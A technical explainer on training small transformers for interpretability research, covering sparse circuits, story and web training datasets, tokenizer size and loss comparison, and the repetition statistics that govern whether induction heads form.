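Anthropic's one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* combines several of these simplifications. It has a width of 256, four 64-dimensional attention heads and a ReLU MLP with 1,024 neurons. It adds fixed sine and cosine position vectors to the embeddings and uses separate token tables for input and output. The researchers trained it on English text and code from Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection, with a context size of 1,024. Training made a single pass over 95,464 sequences in 11,933 steps, or eight sequences per step and about 98 million tokens in total.

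The loss fell from 8.93 to 3.33 nats. A model that gives all 4,096 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 8.32. The loss was still falling when the run stopped, so the model was not fully trained, but this hardly matters for a study of how weights interfere with each other.

Because the model has no normalization, every path from input to output is a fixed product of matrices. The MLP is the exception. Its more readable substitute is a transcoder, a wider layer that the researchers trained to reproduce the MLP's output from 4,096 features. Apart from the transcoder's error, the 331 million direct connections reproduce the model exactly. With 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) and 4,096 output logits, they divide up as follows:

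| Connection | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input directly to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0M |
| Input directly to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0M |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8M |
| Input through a head to logits | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9M |
| Input through a head to features | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9M |
| Attention score between two inputs | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9M |
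| Total | | 331M |

All of this comes from 2.9 million trained weights, so most of the connections can't be independent. The model can still predict correctly by combining its paths. For example, it predicts "E" after "ACETYLCHOLIN", even though each path's top choice is wrong. The direct path from the current token and position most strongly favors " Mrs", the attention heads favor "ely", and the MLP favors "ATION". "E" wins because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

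To separate useful connections from noise, the researchers measured how much each connection changes the model's predictions (its effectiveness) and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss (its helpfulness). A connection's size was a poor guide to either. For example, the spurious link from "IN" to "utions" was only about a thousandth as effective as that token's most effective links. In another case, the largest positive connections to a feature for line breaks came from the position vectors, which made the feature seem to depend on position. The researchers then found that a second route through the attention heads almost canceled these connections.

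Removing the least effective 85% of connections raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Keeping only 1%, which is about as many weights as the original model had, badly hurt performance. In a random sample, 48% of the connections helped on average and 13% had no effect. The researchers estimated that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million numbers to interpret.

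The analysis needed far more data than the training. The transcoder alone used 1.6 billion activation samples, about 17 times the number of training tokens, and the helpfulness estimates used another billion tokens. This is feasible for one layer of width 256. A complete inventory of this kind isn't feasible for the running example, because its larger vocabulary would make the same table far bigger and studying induction requires more than one layer.

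### Training with most weights at zero

The Anthropic researchers trained an ordinary model and then looked for connections to discard. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead forced most weights to be zero while training GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The models started dense, and the fraction of weights allowed to be nonzero shrank during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't spread one concept over many parts of the residual stream.

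To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could perform it with every other component fixed at its average value. At equal training loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models. The researchers also checked that removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

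The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another detects which kind they are. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal. Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the context. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The unpruned model did make that mistake, which is better evidence for the circuit than its having few components would be.

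They partly explain how the model does a third task, keeping track of a variable's type, and the mechanism looks a lot like induction. After the line "current = set()", one head copies the name "current" into the position of "set()". When "current" appears again, a later head uses it as a query to find the position holding the copied name, and copies the type from there. As in an induction circuit, an early head labels a position with a previous token so that a later head can find it.

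The sparsity that makes these circuits readable also makes the model much less capable. For a fixed total number of parameters, a sparser model has smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but training then takes more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. The running example is well below that limit, so the extra computation is the only obstacle.

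### Small circuits that mislead

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, and the main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two pronoun tasks. On a question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. However, a small circuit that performs the task might still differ from what the full model does.

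Drori then tested whether the search could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. In the altered task, the correct next word after "when leo went to the woods," was "is", and with a girl's name in place of "leo" it was "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time. The altered task was harder to fit than the real pronoun task, which needed about 10 components, but since the search could fit both, it may create new circuits as well as find ones the model already uses.

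Other results showed the same problem in the real tasks. In the full model, one head attended from the last word to the name, as expected. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word and produced the right answer only because the components it copied from were nearly inactive except on names. Some components changed their meaning. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned one.

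The most telling test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During pruning, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model, with a width of 3,072, was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these produced circuits that used only the second-name rule and got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

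Normalization may be part of the explanation. A pruned model has smaller vectors, which the final normalization scales up, so a few components can produce an effect that originally took many. When Drori fixed the scales at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scales improved performance on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another, so it isn't a complete solution.

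Drori acknowledges that these results count against the pruning method and leave open whether sparse training itself is useful. The procedures also differed, because Drori set removed components to zero to get smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values. Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful but would have produced circuits with around 100 components for matching a pronoun. A commenter on the post reported that zeroing had generally led to larger circuits in their experiments, and wondered what would happen in models trained without normalization. Gao and colleagues had written that their own test of faithfulness was imperfect.

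Another commenter, who works on decomposing model weights, explained how such errors can arise. If two components matter but push the output in opposite directions, removing both may change nothing, and the search will wrongly discard them. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which discarded components to remove and which to leave in, so as to do the most damage, and to accept that a circuit has captured what matters only if it survives this. Braun and colleagues built the idea into their decomposition of Goodfire's model, and in the linkpost *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* they write that their experience with it casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other means. Their own decomposition withstands only a limited attack. Its predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.8 nats after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps, compared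 with 67 when they set all the weight matrices to zero. They argue that complete resistance wouldn't be desirable, but nobody has established how much is enough.

### The shape of the running example

For the running example, the researcher already knows which two heads to look for and can test them directly, so sparse training would take much more compute and add a new source of error. Two layers are the minimum for the textbook circuit, and the evidence gives little reason to add a third. A width of 512 with eight heads matches gelu-2l, so the researcher can run the same measurements on both models.

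The researcher keeps the MLPs, GELU and normalization because the question is whether altered text stops the circuit from forming in a normal GPT-style model. An attention-only version trained with the same seed and data order is a useful comparison. It has 2.1 million weights in its layers instead of 6.3 million, and if the circuit forms there but not in the full model, the MLPs are the likely cause. The researcher also keeps GPT-2's learned position vectors, so they have to check whether the induction head gets its information through its keys, from a previous-token head, or through its queries, from a head that copied a position.

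## Choosing the training text and the tokenizer

A two-layer model can form an induction circuit, but it will learn one only if the circuit helps it predict the training text. The text also determines what else the model learns, and therefore how much a researcher has to sort through to find the circuit. The options range from artificial puzzles to machine-written children's stories to text from the open web. The choice of tokenizer depends on the text, because most tokens in a vocabulary built for the web would go unused in children's stories.

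### Puzzles with a known answer

In the item-and-label task of Muşat and colleagues, a short rule generates all of the data, so the researcher knows the right answer to every question but not how the model computes it. With Tracr, the researcher knows the mechanism too, because the tool compiles a program into transformer weights. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. The models in InterpBench, which builds on Tracr, keep the same circuits but have weights closer to those of a normally trained model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses these models to grade AI agents that explain circuits, since anyone can look up a component's role in the original program.

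Synthetic tasks are the best data for testing an interpretability tool. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) points out that results from them are weak evidence about language models, because models trained on these tasks never process natural language. Training only on induction problems, for example, strongly favors learning induction, while ordinary text gives a model many other ways to lower the loss.

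### Stories for small models

GPT-2 small, with about 125 million parameters, could rarely write more than a few coherent words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English itself was too hard for small models or whether their training text was too broad. To find out, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would know. Those two models tend to write much the same story each time, so each prompt included a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words ("decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", for example). Many prompts also required a feature such as a dialogue or a bad ending.

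Eldan and Li trained models of many shapes on the stories and had GPT-4 grade their writing out of ten. The scores for following instructions come from a variant of the dataset in which each story follows a set of requirements.

| Model | Loss on held-out stories | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, width 768 | 1.54 | 7.35 | 7.25 | 5.81 |
| 2 layers, width 768 | 1.31 | 8.01 | 8.42 | 7.97 |
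| 2 layers, width 512 | 1.39 | 7.72 | 7.90 | 7.76 |
| 12 layers, width 512 | 1.19 | 8.46 | 9.11 | 8.21 |
| GPT-2 large (774M parameters) | – | 6.43 | 6.04 | – |

The model in the third row has the same depth and width as the running example, and it beats a far larger GPT-2. The comparison favors the small models because the test consists of children's stories and GPT-2 was trained on web pages. But it shows that a model needs few layers to write fluent English if the subject matter is narrow enough. At width 768, adding a second layer helped most with following instructions, which Eldan and Li think relies heavily on attention across the whole text.

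Finke and colleagues found two main problems with TinyStories. The stories are formulaic (59% contain "once upon a time" and 28% contain "there was a little"), and they have no labels, so it is hard to select stories by theme, such as betrayal. The dataset also contains duplicates, encoding errors and some graphic violence.

Their replacement, SimpleStories, has 2 million stories in English and about as many in Japanese, all generated by GPT-4o-mini. Every prompt set a theme (such as responsibility), a topic (secret societies), a style (lyric) and a narrative feature (inner monologue). Half of the prompts also set a grammatical feature, and a third set a type of author. To vary the openings, the prompt specified the first word's part of speech and initial letter. This mostly worked. The most common four-word phrase is now "took a deep breath", which appears in 7.5% of stories. But "a girl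 named mia" and "a boy named leo" each appear in nearly 3%, which is presumably why Drori's test sentences were about Leo and Mia.

The prompt settings can be used as labels, but a story may not match what its prompt asked for. Given 200 stories and the list of options, GPT-4o-mini recovered the topic 49% of the time, the theme 22.5%, the narrative feature 15.5% and the style 14.5%. All of these are above chance (there are 48 topics), but anyone filtering by style should read a sample first. The topic labels are good enough to build controlled datasets. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes training sets of about 200,000 stories each, limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics, to vary the diversity of the text while keeping the amount the same.

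Finke and colleagues had a GPT-based judge score 200 stories from each of their five models for originality, coherence, grammar and quality. They report better scores than TinyStories-33M on all four, although its grammar score nearly matched that of their best model. Because a GPT model also wrote the training stories, the judge's scores may be biased toward that style. Good writing also doesn't make a model easy to interpret. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that nothing yet replaces researchers' own judgment of how easy a model is to work with, and they recommend reading random samples from each dataset before choosing.

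Researchers were still using both collections in 2026. *Spectral Reach* (2026) trained eight models of 1.2 to 134 million parameters on SimpleStories. Korznikov and colleagues released 35 five-layer models trained on TinyStories specifically for interpretability. Their main model has 8,192 MLP neurons per layer but lets only 8 of them act on each token, which pushes each neuron to specialize. GPT-4o-mini was 87% accurate at judging from a short description of a neuron whether a passage activated it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. The sparsity applies only to the MLPs, so the models are less useful for studying attention heads.

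Stories leave out the facts, arguments, code and long documents that make up most of the web. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) expected models trained on TinyStories to form simpler circuits, such as one that identifies who receives something in a sentence, but not very intricate ones. The dataset is also small enough that longer training runs repeat it. Two million stories of 175 words come to about 350 million words, so Korznikov and colleagues must have used every story roughly ten times to train each model on 4.9 billion tokens.

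### How quirks in the text end up in the weights

Finke and colleagues' two one-layer bilinear models show how formulaic text affects a model. In the one trained on TinyStories, about 80% of the top 100 links between tokens joined pieces of a single word, such as "prov" and "ided". Another 10% joined two whole words, such as "ran" and "to", with "once" and "upon" at rank 70. The last 10% involved stray characters from encoding errors. One link ran from a euro sign to a quotation mark, and a researcher unaware of the errors could spend a long time trying to explain it.

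Nearly all the top links in the SimpleStories model joined word pieces, such as "anx" and "iety". Common word pairs like "want to" were much rarer among them than among the top links in the TinyStories model. When the training text repeats stock phrases less often, those phrases take up less of the model's weights.

Newer story collections have quirks too. Halder and Mukherjee (2026), in *Multilingual TinyStories*, present 132,942 stories in 17 Indian languages. They removed Latin letters from 41% of the Punjabi stories, and a published sample contains empty brackets, presumably where English words were. A model trained on such stories would learn to write empty brackets. Simple arithmetic can reveal some faults before training. For example, the Manipuri portion has 4,870 stories but only 71,024 tokens, or about 15 tokens per story, far too few for the five to eight sentences requested in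 the prompts.

### Natural text and code

Only natural text can support claims about the kind of model that people use. When choosing a corpus, its contents matter more than its overall quality. *The Pile* (2021) compared models trained on samples of about 40 gigabytes from three sources: the Pile, a filtered web corpus called CC-100, and unfiltered web pages. On held-out text from the Pile, the error was 0.93 bits per byte (a unit explained below) for the model trained on the Pile, 1.31 for CC-100 and 1.12 for the unfiltered pages. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the accuracies were 50.1%, 49.7% and 43.8% in the same order. The Pile's large advantage over CC-100 nearly vanished on text from elsewhere, so most of it probably reflected familiarity with the Pile's own mixture of text.

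FineWeb is a simpler choice for English web text. Common Corpus is useful when the researcher wants openly licensed text or code, and Anthropic used text from it to train its one-layer model. However, labels in natural corpora can be misleading. The Anthropic researchers kept only documents labeled as English or as code, but *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes one feature that responds to Chinese text and another that responds to the ends of French words. A document needed only one of the two labels, so a code file full of Chinese comments would have passed the filter.

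Researchers don't control what natural text contains, but as a compromise they can change a small part of it. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) trained a baseline GPT-2 small model on 100 million tokens of FineWeb. It then trained comparison models with the same settings, but with 1% of the text replaced by synthetic sentences meant to teach particular points of grammar. Only about 3,000 of those sentences showed the targeted construction. Any difference between the models therefore comes from a small, known change in otherwise ordinary text.

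Another 2026 dataset, SYNTH, consists of text rewritten and expanded from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. According to *It's All Training* (2026), it is meant for training capable models on less text, and the smallest model trained on it has 56 million parameters. SYNTH might still suit a study of how small models store facts, because researchers can trace the facts back to a fixed list of articles.

### How large a vocabulary

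GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens greatly increases the parameter count of a narrow model. The smallest SimpleStories model has four layers and a width of 128. With GPT-2's vocabulary it would have about 7.2 million parameters instead of 1.25 million, and nearly nine tenths of them would be in the token table. A large vocabulary also slows training. In the running example, scoring every token in the vocabulary takes 25.7 million multiplications per prediction, four times as many as the weight matrices in the model's two layers require. The scores for one batch take up 3.3 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

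Finke and colleagues built a tokenizer for SimpleStories with only 4,096 tokens, including common prefixes and suffixes such as "un" and "ing". They compared it with GPT-2's tokenizer in the same 12-layer architecture. The model with the new tokenizer scored 26.7 points higher for coherence and 27.5 points higher for quality on the judge's 100-point scale, even though the smaller vocabulary cut it from 65 to 35 million parameters. The gain may not come from vocabulary size alone, because the new tokenizer also splits words differently. They didn't test an ordinary tokenizer with the same vocabulary size, or a custom tokenizer on TinyStories.

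You can sometimes shorten an existing tokenizer instead of building one from scratch. The Anthropic researchers kept the first 4,096 tokens of the tokenizer from an existing model, Pleias-1.2B. This works because byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual method for building a vocabulary, starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new token. The earliest merges are the most common ones and don't depend on later merges, so the start of the vocabulary is a working tokenizer.

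A small vocabulary splits more words into pieces, so the same text contains more repeated token sequences that an induction head can complete. If "decorations" becomes "decor" and "ations", a story that repeats the word also repeats that pair of tokens, and an induction head can use the first pair to predict "ations" in the second. The model can memorize the pair for a common word, but not for an invented name. Splitting words into more pieces also means that 512 tokens cover less text.

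Treating every word as one token avoids splitting words into pieces. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) reports experiments on TinyStories with a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words, numbers and punctuation marks. The researchers had to discard every story that contained anything else, which made the training text even simpler than usual. They also ran a version with a 10,000-token BPE vocabulary.

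### Comparing losses across tokenizers

Loss per token depends on how much text each token covers. Predicting the next letter is easier than predicting the next word, but a model that works letter by letter has to make many more predictions. The same issue arises in chemistry, where a molecule can be written in several notations. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), the SELFIES notation had the lowest loss per token, but it needed about 155 tokens per molecule, compared with 47 for SMILES, and its total loss per molecule was higher.

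For text, the usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss in nats ÷ ln 2

Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) turns nats into bits. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical models given the same English text. The first has about 4 bytes per token, the rule of thumb in *The Life of a Token* (2026), and the second has 3 because its vocabulary is smaller.

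| Vocabulary | Loss per token | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,257 | 3.90 nats | 5.63 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 4,096 | 3.33 nats | 4.80 | 3 | 1.60 |

The second model has the lower loss per token but needs more bits to encode the same text. Bytes per token should be counted on the held-out text rather than estimated with a rule of thumb. If the first tokenizer averaged 4.5 bytes per token, its model would score 1.25 instead of 1.41.

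*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated the score of an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of single bytes, the model needs 8 bits per byte. With BPE tokenizers on English web text, the score falls to a minimum of 3.24 at a vocabulary of 24,114 tokens, then rises to 3.93 at about a million. The BPE scores are lower than 8 because the tokenizer has learned a vocabulary of common strings, and a random choice among common strings produces ordinary English more often than a random choice among bytes does.

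Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no score can meet all three of these conditions: it is best only for the true distribution of text, it is equal for any two models that give every text the same probability, and it is equal for all untrained models, whatever their tokenizers. Bits per byte is still the right measure of how well a model and its tokenizer together predict a text, but it's a worse guide to ability. In 85 versions of one network that differed in their tokenizers, its correlation with test scores ranged from +0.02 on grammar to −0.30 on math problems. Lower bits per byte are better, so a useful guide would have a strongly negative correlation.

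The simplest solution is to use the same tokenizer in every model being compared. Loss per token is then a fair measure, as long as the models are tested on the same text.

### Packing and held-out text

Documents rarely match the context size, so the training script has to cut and join them. The Anthropic researchers filled each sequence of 1,024 tokens with consecutive documents, put a delimiter token before each one, and discarded whatever didn't fit. A common alternative is to join the documents into one stream and cut it every 512 tokens. This discards no text, but many sequences start in the middle of a document. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* avoids joining stories by keeping only those with at least 201 tokens and cutting them to that length, which excludes short stories and the endings of long ones.

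Packing can create repetition that isn't in any single document. Attention reaches back across the delimiter into the previous document unless the training script blocks it. Since 59% of TinyStories contain "once upon a time", both stories in about a third of randomly chosen pairs would contain it, and an induction head could copy the phrase from one story to the next. Any count of repeated tokens should use the packed sequences, not the separate documents.

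Held-out text has to come from documents the model wasn't trained on. The safest method is to set aside whole files before doing anything else. Schaeffer and Koyejo reserved the last eight files of a deduplicated FineWeb subset, and the Anthropic researchers reserved one file in ten. SimpleStories needs extra care because GPT-4o-mini often wrote several stories from one prompt. If stories from the same prompt end up in both the training and test sets, the test will be slightly too easy. SimpleStories comes with a test set of about 20,000 stories.

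### The text for the running example

The running example trains on FineWeb with GPT-2's tokenizer, since a smaller vocabulary would change the amount of repetition in the text before the researcher had altered anything. The large token table is acceptable at this size. The training script joins the documents into one stream, with GPT-2's end-of-text token between them, and cuts it into 512-token sequences. Attention can cross document boundaries, as in many GPT-style training scripts. The researcher sets aside whole files of unaltered text and measures every model's loss on them, including models trained on altered text.

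With SimpleStories and its 4,096-token vocabulary, the same two-layer model would have 8.4 million parameters instead of 32 million, and its initial loss should be near 8.3 nats instead of 10.8. Each sequence would hold about two stories, so packing would matter more. Training on a billion tokens would probably take more than one pass through the dataset. This setup would suit a first attempt or a study of the trained weights. But even if the circuit formed on stories that repeat a name like Mia every few sentences, it might not form on web pages that rarely repeat a name.

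## What the data must contain for induction heads to form

An induction head is useful when a token repeats and is followed by the same token as before. A researcher can count how often this happens before training. Aoyama and colleagues count how often tokens repeat separately from how often the same token follows, because a text can have a lot of the first and little of the second. For example, "the" repeats constantly but usually with a different noun after it, while a rare surname may repeat only once but with the same tokens in the same order.

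### Repetition frequency and repetition reliability

Repetition frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already occurred in that sequence. Repetition reliability is the share of those repeated tokens after which an earlier continuation comes again. For a sequence of n tokens, both follow from simple counts:

frequency = (sum of count − 1 over all distinct tokens) ÷ n

reliability = (sum of count − 1 over all distinct pairs of neighboring tokens) ÷ (sum of count − 1 over all distinct tokens)

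Take the sequence "Mia fed Leo and Mia fed Rex and Leo slept", with each word as one token. Four of its ten tokens are repeats:

| Position | Repeated token | Next token | Next token the first time | Same pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mia | fed | fed | yes |
| 6 | fed | Rex | Leo | no |
| 8 | and | Leo | Mia | no |
| 9 | Leo | slept | and | no |

The frequency is 4/10, or 0.4, and the reliability is 1/4, or 0.25. A head that copied at every opportunity would be right once and wrong three times. Multiplying frequency by reliability gives 0.1, the number of repeated pairs per token.

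Aoyama and colleagues began with real text from the CC-100 web corpus. Deleting repeated pairs would have broken the grammar, so they cut the text into 64-token chunks and varied the share of training chunks with at least one repeated pair. A larger share produced stronger induction heads, but they didn't form earlier. When 30% of chunks had a repeated pair, no induction head formed. This method treats a chunk with one repeated pair the same as a chunk with ten, so for finer control they had to generate the text themselves.

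### Sixty models with controlled repetition

They counted how often each token follows another in CC-100, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and generated 64-token sequences by sampling each token according to how often it follows the previous one. The first 32 tokens of a sequence never repeat. In the remaining 32, the generator makes tokens repeat with a chosen frequency and reliability. The resulting text is meaningless, but its pairs of adjacent tokens are as plausible as those in web text.

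Aoyama and colleagues trained one model for each combination of ten frequencies (from 0.01 to 0.9) and six reliabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). All 60 models had two layers, eight heads per layer and a width of 768. For each model, they measured the prefix-matching score of the best head, which is that head's average attention to the token it should copy.

The grid has a clear edge. At a frequency of 0.1, a reliability of 0.3 was enough for an induction head to form, and 0.2 was not. At a reliability of 0.1, no induction head formed at any frequency, even when the generator aimed to make nine tokens in ten repeats. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores, which gives this boundary:

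reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability on the fitted boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

The boundary marks where the predicted score reaches 0.5, but a head can be recognizable at a much lower score. This is why a reliability of 0.3 was enough in the grid, even though the middle row puts the boundary higher. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the fitted curve predicts a score of about 0.24, compared with about 0.02 for evenly spread attention at this context size. The fit also has a typical error of about 0.14, so a dataset slightly below the boundary may still produce an induction head.

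### Why reliability matters more

In the fitted curve, reliability has more than two and a half times the weight of frequency. Aoyama and colleagues support this by swapping the two values. They argue that a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 gives as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, since the product is the same.

In the published algorithm, reliability also affects how often pairs repeat. The token that completes a repeated pair is itself a repeat, so it can start another repeated pair. When reliability is high, one repetition sets off a run of them. The algorithm implies about 13 repeated pairs per sequence at a frequency setting of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but only about 3 at a frequency setting of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1. Part of the advantage of high reliability in the grid therefore comes from more repetition.

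A better comparison still supports the conclusion. An induction head formed with frequency set to 0.1 and reliability to 0.3, which gives about 1.3 repeated pairs per sequence. None formed with frequency at 0.9 and reliability at 0.1, even though those settings give about 2.9 pairs per sequence, more than twice as many.

A short calculation shows why this makes sense. Suppose a model without an induction head gives the correct continuation a probability of q, and the true reliability is r. The most that a copying rule can save, per repeated token, is

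r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) nats

With q = 0.01, this saving is 0.14 nats at a reliability of 0.1 and 0.78 nats at 0.3. Raising the reliability from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore multiplies the total saving by more than five, while tripling the frequency only triples it.

By the same formula, reliability helps only when it exceeds q, the probability the model already assigns to the token. If both are 0.1, an induction head doesn't help. Much of the repetition in English gives an induction head little to add. "Of the" recurs in almost every document, but a table of common word pairs predicts it nearly as well as an induction head could.

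### What web text contains

Aoyama and colleagues also measured both statistics in four natural corpora. These are their averages with GPT-2's tokenizer:

| Corpus | Frequency, 64 tokens | Reliability, 64 tokens | Frequency, 512 tokens | Reliability, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
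| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Longer sequences contain more repetition because there is more earlier text to repeat. The tokenizer matters less than the corpus. On FineWeb with 512-token sequences, reliability is 0.28 with T5's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and 0.23 with LLaMA 3's vocabulary of 128,000.

Induction heads can form even when the training data falls below the fitted boundary, so the boundary is unsuitable as a pass mark. The CC-100 row has a frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of only 0.07, while the boundary at that frequency is at a reliability of 0.30. A 64-token sequence from this corpus contains about 11 repeated tokens and, on average, less than one repeated pair. Induction heads still formed in models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on ordinary CC-100 text at this context size.

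The most likely explanation is that average reliability hides differences between tokens. The generator applied the same reliability to every token. In natural text, "the" lowers the average, but the pieces of an unusual name almost always follow each other, and a model can learn to copy after the name and ignore "the". Aoyama and colleagues leave open how much reliability varies between words. Until someone measures this, it is best to use the boundary to compare generated datasets and to compare natural text only with other natural text.

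### Word order, categories and rare words

Repetition isn't the only property of language that might encourage induction heads. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the CC-100 word statistics with invented ones, which allowed them to switch three properties on or off:

- Local dependency means that the current token affects which token is likely next. Without it, each token is an independent draw from one fixed distribution.
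- Categories are groups of tokens with similar continuations, roughly like parts of speech.
- The shape of the token distribution was uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian. In a Zipfian distribution, which resembles natural language, a few tokens are very common and a great many are rare.

They then varied the amount of repetition, as before. With frequency and reliability both at 0.1, no combination of properties produced an induction head, so some repetition was necessary. With both at 0.9, every dataset with local dependency produced one, whatever its categories or distribution. Categories and distribution mattered only near the boundary between too little repetition and enough. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the only dataset to produce an induction head was Zipfian and had both local dependency and categories.

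It is less clear whether local dependency is necessary. In models trained without it, no head had a high prefix-matching score, even with both values at 0.9. But some of these models still copied correctly, and some of their heads strongly raised the logit of the right token. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain the mismatch and suggest that these heads may work by a different mechanism.

The datasets with local dependency were also more predictable overall. Before repetition was added, they had about 6.2 to 6.5 bits of uncertainty per token, compared with 9.5 to 13.3 for those without it. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from overall predictability rather than local dependency.

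### Copying competes with memorizing

A model can predict a continuation by copying it from the context or by retrieving it from its weights. Several earlier studies created tasks that either method could solve, to see which one a model would learn.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer to label a handwritten character after seeing eight others, each followed by its label. The characters came from 1,623 classes, and each class kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character's class also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could find the label in the context. The researchers tested whether it used the context by giving it unfamiliar characters with arbitrary labels, which it could not have memorized. They also tested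 whether it had memorized labels from training, using familiar characters that were absent from the context.

Models copied more and memorized less when sequences were burstier, when there were more classes (because each class was then rarer), when a class could have different labels in different sequences, and when the characters within a class varied more. The last result surprised the researchers because variation makes the task harder, but it hurt memorizing more than copying. Some models that had learned to copy later went back to memorizing.

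Making the class frequencies more unequal reduced copying on new characters. But with a Zipf exponent of about 1, close to that of many natural languages, copying remained strong and the model also memorized the ten most common classes. It never memorized the rare ones.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a much simpler network, with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small classifier. The items were random vectors instead of images. The network was simple enough to analyze, and its copying depended on an induction head that formed abruptly. A model of that head with two trainable parameters, plus the classifier, showed the same dependence on the data.

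In Reddy's explanation, memorizing and copying compete, and whichever brings the loss near zero first removes the training signal for learning the other. More classes, or more variation within them, slow memorizing, while burstiness speeds up copying. With Zipfian data, the network memorizes common classes quickly, but the many rare ones keep the loss high enough for an induction head to form. When some training sequences were not bursty, Reddy's network always ended up memorizing, because copying couldn't solve those sequences.

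Musat and colleagues put a number on this competition for a two-layer attention-only model. Suppose a fraction f of the queries involve rare tokens, which the model can't memorize, and a common token departs from its usual partner a fraction v of the time. Once the model has memorized the usual partners, the gradient that builds the induction circuit shrinks to

f + (1 − f)v

times its former size. If both fractions are 0.1, the circuit gets 19% of the gradient it would have had. Burstiness has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the gradient is about b times as large. The proof assumes idealized embeddings and leaves out MLPs, but it makes the role of rare and changeable word pairs precise.

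These tasks may overstate how important copying is in language modeling. They require the model to predict only one label, at a known position, and every item is directly followed by its label, whereas a language model has to predict every token and most positions offer nothing useful to copy. A small model also can't memorize natural text well enough to bring its loss near zero, so the idea that a model learns either to memorize or to copy, but not both, describes ordinary pretraining poorly.

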